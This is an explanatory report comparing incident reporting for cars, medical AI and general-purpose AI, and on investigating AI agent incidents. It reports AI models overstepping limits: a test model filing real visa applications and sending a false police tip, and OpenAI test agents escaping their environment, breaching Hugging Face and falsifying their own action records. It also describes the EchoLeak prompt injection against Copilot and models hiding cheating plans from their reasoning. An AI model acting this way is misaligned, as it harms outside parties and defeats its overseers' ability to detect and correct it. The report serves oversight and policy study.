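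NHTSA expects these changes and the companies' growing experience to cut the time they spend on reports from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Dropping the duplicates probably did little harm, because NHTSA found that they sometimes caused confusion. But companies also no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report, which makes it harder to tell a month without crashes from a forgotten report.

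In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the collection and received fourteen. It decided to keep the order unchanged for now and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It declined to add near misses, total mileage or independent verification of reports. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, after which it can ask a company for more information.

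### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

A carmaker's count of crashes, like an airline's count of pilot reports, depends partly on how many it hears about. It also depends on how far its cars drive.

Suppose one carmaker's cars drive 50 million miles with driver assistance on and have two reportable crashes per million miles, or 100 in total. The cars transmit data automatically, so the company learns of 90. A second carmaker's cars drive 20 million miles and crash at twice the rate, for a total of 80 crashes. That company depends on owners to tell it about crashes and learns of only 20, so the first company reports four and a half times as many crashes even though its cars are safer.

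Even after dividing by mileage, the second company's more dangerous cars would still look safer, with 1.0 reported crashes per million miles compared with 1.8 for the first. A fair comparison also requires that the companies detect a similar share of their crashes and drive on similar roads, since a mile on an empty motorway is easier than a mile in a city centre.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that comparing crash reports from Level 2 cars and robotaxis can mislead. Many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was on, and their manufacturers may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Robotaxi operators usually have detailed data. The reporting thresholds also differ, and companies have sometimes put crashes in the wrong category. Comparisons over time can mislead too, because the 2025 amendment changed which crashes must be reported.

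NHTSA does not collect fleet sizes or mileage under the order, and says that would change the order's purpose and add to the burden. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for individual defects.

### Late reports and missing details

Even a regulator looking only for defects needs prompt reports. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in 2025 after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Claims Journal (2025) reports that Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A long gap between a crash and its report does not by itself prove a violation, because the deadline depends on when the company learned of the crash. An auditor therefore has to check when data from the car reached the company, as well as the dates on the forms.

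According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a crash can destroy the equipment that would transmit data about it to Tesla, and this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Automatic reporting could therefore miss some of the worst crashes, although Tesla can also learn about fatal crashes from police and journalists.

On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the central strip of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* (2026), citing the car news site Electrek, says Tesla learned of the crash from the media. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. It marked as confidential its description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant for that stretch of road.

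The order lets companies claim only those three fields as confidential. NHTSA still receives them, but they are the fields outside researchers need most. Nobody can tell from the public entry whether the software or the driver was steering when the car left the road.

Other dangerous behaviour causes no crash. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance could contribute to a patient's death, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not require a report of the delay, because its definition of a crash requires a physical impact. A hazard analysis that included the constraint "the car must not obstruct emergency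 crews" would have produced a separate trigger for reporting.

NHTSA objects to near-miss reports because of their cost. It estimates that each report takes two hours, so filing one for every near miss would be expensive. Companies could instead send monthly totals for a few defined events, such as a car blocking an emergency vehicle. They would all have to use the same definitions, or the totals would have the same weakness as the crash counts.

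### How device reports reach the FDA

In the US, AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, but it does not usually regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A general-purpose chatbot may therefore influence what a patient does about a symptom without counting as a medical device.

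The FDA keeps reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients. This system works for an infusion pump that keeps running after a nurse cancels it, because the fault happens at a definite time, to a particular patient, in a machine that someone can take away and examine.

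Cohen (2025), Boris Babic and other colleagues reviewed 943 reported adverse events linked to AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. They describe the study as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices on the market. Summaries of the study give the number of devices as either 823 or about 950, so there was roughly one reported event per device over the whole period. That might mean that the devices are very safe, or that staff do not recognise their failures or do not connect them with the software. The researchers concluded that the FDA's system was "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of these devices.

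MAUDE picks up some problems before anyone gets hurt. Of 266 reports about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021, 66 per cent described a hazard that could have caused harm and 16 per cent described actual harm. Only 4 per cent described near misses in which someone stepped in. These figures exclude problems that nobody reported.

### Failures that do not look like malfunctions

Babic and colleagues identified a more basic gap. A gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event, so there is nothing to report. Even when the software has not changed, its accuracy can fall because a hospital's patients or equipment no longer resemble those in the developer's data.

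Suppose the invented hospital buys a program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The hospital scans 1,000 patients a year who have such a bleed, and in testing the program found 95 per cent of them. The hospital then installs a new scanner, which handles a fifth of these patients. On its images, the program finds only 75 per cent of bleeds. Over a year it misses:

**800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.25 = 90**

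Everyone expected the program to miss 50 bleeds, so no single miss looks like a malfunction to the doctor who spots it. The problem becomes clear only when someone sorts the misses by scanner. In an average month, the new scanner produces about 17 scans with a bleed, and the program misses about four of them. If the program still missed only 5 per cent of bleeds, it would miss four or more out of 17 less than 1 per cent of the time. The hospital could therefore have found the problem within a month or two, without waiting for an injury.

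An average can hide worse results for a group of patients in the same way. If the program found only 75 per cent of bleeds in a group that made up a twentieth of the patients, and 95 per cent in everyone else, its overall result would be 94 per cent. A one-point fall would be unlikely to worry anyone, yet patients in that group would face five times the usual risk of a missed bleed. A hospital can find this only if it records who belongs to the group, and if the group is small, it may also have to pool its results with other hospitals.

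The hardest failure to detect is a wrong answer that a clinician believes. If the program wrongly marks a scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, the record shows two matching opinions and no error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human overseers failed to notice inaccurate outputs. To find such errors, the hospital could look for patients who came back within a week with a bleed and reread their first scans. It would probably learn more this way than by asking a second radiologist, who has not seen the program's answer, to read a random sample of the cleared scans. If 20 of 9,000 cleared scans contained bleeds, a random sample of 500 would include about one of them.

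All this checking takes staff time, and Coleman (2025) argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that hospitals will not do it if it costs too much. Coleman would limit AI-specific monitoring to devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, which would include the brain-scan program. But the hospital has to judge in advance which devices are predictable, and a program can seem predictable until someone changes the scanner. A cheap test after each such change would be a sensible minimum for the devices Coleman would leave out.

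### From a finding to a safer program

Once the hospital has traced the misses to the new scanner, it can change the **conditions of use** the same day by telling radiologists to read that scanner's images without the program. The hospital doesn't need anyone's permission to do this. But if the program also moved urgent scans to the front of the queue, the change could create a new hazard, so the hospital would need another way to prioritize them.

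The manufacturer is responsible for changing the model. It could retrain the model on images from the new scanner, then test it on images not used in training. The test should include images from the old scanners and from each patient group, because retraining can improve results for some scanners or patients and worsen them for others. The manufacturer should also warn every other hospital with the new scanner, since each may have seen only a few misses.

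The finding should also affect the **permitted updates**. The FDA can approve in advance a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a manufacturer may make later and how it will test them. If the plan covers new types of scanner, the manufacturer can release the retrained program once it passes the agreed tests. If those tests measured only average accuracy, the plan is flawed, and the manufacturer should ask the FDA to approve a pass mark for every scanner and patient group.

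The failed assumption in the hazard analysis was that all the hospital's scans resembled those used in testing. The hospital should now check this whenever it installs a scanner or changes a scanner's settings. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of device regulators, covers manufacturers' decisions throughout a device's life. Each country decides what to adopt from it, and it is not addressed to the hospital that buys the scanner.

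### Who can notice, explain and fix a failure

| | Automated driving | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | People at the scene, police, or the company through the car's data | Often nobody, unless the hospital compares outputs with later diagnoses |
| Who can reconstruct it | The company, if the car recorded enough; NHTSA can demand the data | The hospital and manufacturer together, because one has the patient's record and the other has the model |
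| Who can require a fix | NHTSA, through a recall | The FDA, through a recall; the hospital can only stop using the program |

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the radiologist who corrects one report, the people who watch for a decline across many cases, and a compliance officer who can insist on retraining. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A hospital's safety officer could easily be in that position if the hospital buys a program that only its manufacturer can change. The hospital can reduce this problem by requiring in the purchase contract that the manufacturer investigate when accuracy falls below a stated level and tell other customers what it finds.

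NHTSA has begun to regulate cars more flexibly. In July 2026 it exempted Zoox, a robotaxi company, from parts of eight vehicle safety standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA can issue operating authorisations that it updates and expands as the technology matures. NHTSA could then base the next expansion on earlier reports, for instance by keeping the cars out of an area until they could give way to ambulances there.

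In both industries, software updates can make a failure impossible to reproduce. NHTSA wants companies to report even minor crashes monthly instead of quarterly, partly because they can change a car's software remotely. For each scan, a hospital should keep the image, the AI program's version and answer, and the radiologist's decision, so that an investigator can later run the same version on the same image.

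## Reporting incidents with general-purpose AI

A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans does only one task, so a hospital can compare its answers with what later happens to the patients. General-purpose AI is used for many tasks. The same large language model may draft contracts in one product and give health advice in another. It may also run as an AI agent, which uses software tools to take actions without a person approving each one.

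Harm from a general-purpose model can be spread so thinly that nobody sees a pattern. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong advice in one of every 100,000 health conversations, and apps from 200 companies together handle 50 million of these conversations a year. That makes 500 dangerous answers a year, but only two or three per app. If users complain about a tenth of them, a typical company hears of one every four years. The company would have little reason to worry, as was true of managers at the nuclear plants where valves stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident.

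General-purpose AI also has no agreed standard of normal operation. An investigator can compare a flight with its clearance and checklists, but whether an AI output is a failure can depend on its use. An invented court case is a serious failure in a legal brief but may be what a novelist asked for.

Some incidents happen before a model reaches any customer, so a reporting system that relied on customers' complaints would miss them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

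### What counts as an incident

Organisations that collect reports of AI incidents disagree about whether to include events that harmed nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. The visa applications might count as a near harm in the database, but they probably don't meet the OECD's definition.

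Sidhu and colleagues also ask when repeated failures should count as one incident. The 500 dangerous answers could be counted as one incident or 500, and either number alone would be misleading. A single record of the fault, listing how often it occurred and in which products, would preserve both numbers. NASA does something similar when it combines several pilots' reports of the same event.

### What public databases can show

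The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and ranks its most frequent contributors to encourage them. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. Both can show that a particular kind of failure has happened, which helps developers whose hazard analysis left it out.

The number of entries in an incident database can't show how often AI incidents happen, just as the number of pilots' reports can't show how often aviation incidents happen. A famous chatbot may have more entries than an obscure billing program that does far more harm, because journalists write more about the chatbot.

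Entries in public AI incident databases rarely explain why something went wrong, because the developer has the logs and the public doesn't. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups, not from the companies that could supply it.

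Classifying the entries is difficult too. The database offers several schemes, some sorting incidents by cause and others by type of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues say nobody has applied any of them to every entry. They add that a scheme based on technical methods and written before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

Outside reports are still necessary when developers monitor their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A monitor may record a fluent answer as a success even though the person who followed the advice knows it was wrong.

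### What the law requires

Governments can demand information that journalists can't get. The main reporting duties in the EU, California and New York differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National regulators | No | No; it covers systems on the EU market |
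| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, as above | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Not spelled out |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Only through the deception trigger | Only if a trigger applies |
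| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Same as California | Same as California |

As of December 2026, only Article 55 and SB 53 impose duties on developers of general-purpose models that are already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the law's 72-hour reporting deadline when she signed it in December 2025. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

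Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

A short deadline does not ensure prompt reporting if it starts only when the developer discovers the problem, as California's does. On 18 July 2026, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and notified the police in early October. A company could do the same and still meet a 15-day deadline, even though the police had held a false lead for more than two months. Regulators therefore need every report to give the dates when the event happened, when the developer found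 it and when the developer told those affected.

### An attack below California's threshold

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank.

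The wording of SB 53 makes that unsurprising. No deaths or injuries are known, and the law reserves "catastrophic risk" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That leaves the deception trigger, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. It excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack on another company doesn't meet that test by itself.

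OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU law does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A competitor could run a similar test with the same weakness without any official warning.

California's high threshold has a purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules, and says Illinois and New York have followed its example. But the law has missed one of the most informative events of its first year. The paper says California needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and leaves open how officials should sort that information.

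### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in the incident reporting systems of nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven design choices: the system's aim, who reports to whom, what type of incident it covers, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

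Their main lesson is that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, the same problem that led the FAA to have NASA collect pilots' reports. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, for example a voluntary one like those in aviation and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to a regulator's audit. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, draws a related distinction between continuous exchange of safety knowledge and formal notification of a government body. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

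They also recommend collecting reports from several groups, because each sees different things. Researchers estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of the reports, but added information about another 7 per cent that others had also reported. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for people in different jobs, and pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres.

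In the health app example, the developer has the model's logs, the app company knows what instructions it gave the model, and the user knows what happened next. If each report recorded the model's exact version, an analyst could connect complaints from different apps. Even with a simple form for app companies, the analyst could find a fault that no single company could recognise alone.

Eight of the nine industries had official or other reporting systems beyond independent databases, which supports creating more than public collections of incidents for AI. But Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and looked for common practices. They did not test whether industries with those practices prevented more harm, and the earlier evidence from hospitals shows that an established system can still miss most harm.

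### What GovAI wants to change

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Several concern what happens after a report, including independent investigations of serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that they make the fixes they promised. It also calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. Three would change what gets reported.

GovAI would require developers to report near misses. Legislators would have to define the term carefully. Hugging Face suffered an actual attack, which was a near miss only in relation to the deaths and injuries that California's law addresses. Basing the reporting requirement on the hazard would avoid disputes over the definition. If the safety constraint is that an agent must not act on systems outside its assigned task, a developer would report any significant breach, whether or not it caused harm.

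GovAI would include incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the false police tip all happened during tests, so a duty that began when a model went on sale would not have covered them.

GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. The FAA's waiver for pilots who report to NASA offers a model. A version for AI could waive fines for an unintended action that a developer reports promptly, but still require the developer to repair the damage and compensate victims. It could exclude companies that let the same safeguard fail repeatedly, much as the FAA refuses its waiver to pilots with a recent violation.

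### The case against wider reporting

Wider reporting could make important cases harder to find. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already produce many alerts that people have to check. Suppose an AI company runs ten million agent tasks a week and its monitors flag one in 1,000. If one flag in 500 is real, the company has 10,000 flags a week but only 20 incidents. Sending the government every flag would be useless, but it could manage reports of the 20 confirmed incidents, with repeats grouped together.

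People still have to read the reports. NASA's aviation reporting system costs roughly $100 a report. At that rate, 10,000 AI reports a month would cost $12 million a year, and checking an agent's logs would probably take longer than reading a pilot's account. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year for all its work, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

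Developers can also reasonably object that a detailed report might reveal trade secrets, such as how they trained an unreleased model, or show attackers an unfixed weakness. A confidential report to the government with a shorter public version would address much of this concern. Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, though, because so few companies build the most advanced models. If companies can decide what is secret, they may withhold the details that other developers most need, as Tesla did in its public crash report.

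Legal exposure may be a stronger deterrent. Hoefer observes that a candid report can describe what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. But easier filing won't persuade a company that fears a lawsuit to report, so their proposal works better alongside a safe harbour than in place of one.

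The laws may also cover the wrong companies as the technology changes. New York decides which models to regulate partly by how much computing power and money went into training them. Matias and Zhang object that this ignores what an agent can do once someone gives it tools. Smaller models are also becoming more capable, and the developer of an **open-weight model**, which anyone can download and run, can't see most of what happens after its release. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and would require reports from organisations throughout the supply chain.

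A rule based on autonomy would cover more of the danger than one based on computing power, but lawyers could disagree for months about whether an agent is "autonomous", while a company can calculate computing power before training starts. A legislature could keep the computing threshold for the heaviest duties and require a much shorter report from any business whose agent acts outside its task and affects someone else.

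### The American federal process

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. In October 2026 the White House began building a reporting process without such a law.

On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Four days later, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. The task force then declared that developers have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy incidents, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It warned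 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator placed on it. A near miss stops short of this but poses a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition covers the internal failures that California's law mostly leaves out.

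After an incident, the agencies want a company to notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised and to make any reports the law requires. They then want it to voluntarily tell CAISSI and an NSA centre what the agent did and why, and to share near misses. The definition excludes actions that an outsider caused by feeding the agent malicious instructions. This separates two problems, but a victim may not know at first which one it is facing, so the first report shouldn't have to specify which it was.

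The practices also give little help to outsiders. TechRadar's article, by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by four developers' agents between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive's company sells protection against such attacks, but the complaint is fair, because the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and outsiders such as the Philadelphia police do neither.

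NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide and may add a section on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI, which is supposed to receive the voluntary reports, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

It isn't yet clear whether the federal system will be for learning or for punishment. In mid-October Clayton said the public wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). By November, officials were urging agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث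 الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, which would protect the victim of a rogue agent rather than its developer.

The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also sits on the task force. Shorouk News reports that his agency had begun preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. Unless the rules keep voluntary reports away from the commission's lawyers, a company that tells the task force about a failure may be supplying evidence against itself.

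Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the task force's vice chair, is responsible for the reporting protocols. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its report, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. On 12 November Michael described progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines for hiring external auditors and setting minimum internal controls, but none for a reporting protocol.

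## Investigating incidents caused by AI agents

To explain why an AI agent broke into another company's computers, investigators need more than a report that it happened. They need records that often only the developer holds, and they may need the model itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine such a break-in, but OpenAI largely set the terms.

### Kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use to study human error. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

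| Kind of cause | Where the fault lies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, or the software that connects the model to its tools | Exact model version, technical documents, a record of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the agent's tools and permissions, or the information it found | The user's instructions, the pages and files the agent read, tool versions, error messages |
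| Cognitive errors | Noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning and a full log of its actions |

By "cognitive errors" they mean faults visible in an agent's behaviour, and they don't assume that it thinks as people do.

They illustrate the scheme with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was that the software didn't filter out the instructions or block the leak, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Separating the user's words more clearly from other text might fix the first error but not the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the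 public accounts don't include the logs and reasoning that would show which explanation is right.

### What investigators need

Logs should record everything that goes into and comes out of the model and its supporting software. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include the model version, settings and tools. Developers would keep sensitive material, such as users' prompts, and give it to investigators on request.

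However, logs may be deleted before anyone notices an incident. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If a customer's agent did something similar and nobody noticed for as long, the logs might already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts.

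A model's **written reasoning**, often called its chain of thought, can reveal a plan that isn't clear from its actions. But the reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can teach it to leave its plans to cheat out of the reasoning. Investigators can check the reasoning against the log, as the NTSB checked the Tempe operator's account against streaming companies' records.

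Training conditions matter because a fault may come from several changes that each looked harmless. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that changes that had each seemed beneficial had combined to cause the problem. A change log would show an investigator what the engineers altered, but only staff interviews could establish why they thought the changes were safe. Ezell and colleagues don't include interviews in their lists of evidence, and their scheme has no separate category for managers who overlook a warning. An investigator would therefore still need something like CAST, which covers the whole safety control structure.

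Finally, investigators may need to **rerun the model**. One rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same instructions. If it misbehaves in one of every 1,000 attempts, investigators would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Reruns also let them change one condition at a time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise computer systems during cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

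### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test communicated with one another without permission, escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and falsified some records of their own actions. OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a security company. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour.

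The outside team had three members, two from METR and one from Redwood. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

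OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the team saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions for the investigation to answer. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

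The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

### Checking that the evidence was complete

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' activity, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing by taking 100 random messages that agents had exchanged and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

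OpenAI then used a simpler search to provide nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The investigators judged that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the messages. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records. They estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, and all the false entries they found were small tests.

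The team would have missed this if it had stopped after the planned two days. Other investigators could use the same check whenever a company selects the evidence, if they have a separate list of events to sample from.

### Using AI to investigate AI

The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If they averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one and about 36 working years to read them all.

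The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One of these agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had put a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive.

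GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI the work would have been impossible in the time available.

Future investigators could reduce this problem by running a second company's model on the same records. They could also check a random sample of the AI's findings by hand. If all 60 findings in a sample were correct, the overall error rate would probably be below 5 per cent. This check would not show what the AI had overlooked, so investigators could also plant known events in copies of the transcripts and count how many the AI found.

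### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no action |
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
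| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of a shared software service, which had failed the night before | Staff took it offline, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led to the same kind of test | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found evidence linking them to Hugging Face |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

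Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It says that when testing resumed, its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. As at Three Mile Island, some people had seen the danger, but the information did not change what the organisation did.

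An investigator using CAST would ask why letting the test continue seemed reasonable on 27 June. The on-call staff may have thought the agents were still contained, or lacked the authority to stop an important test, and each explanation would call for a different remedy. The reason isn't clear from OpenAI's report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response procedures separately. The outside team could not provide the missing explanation, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and remedies, and its interviews concerned the agents' behaviour and the data.

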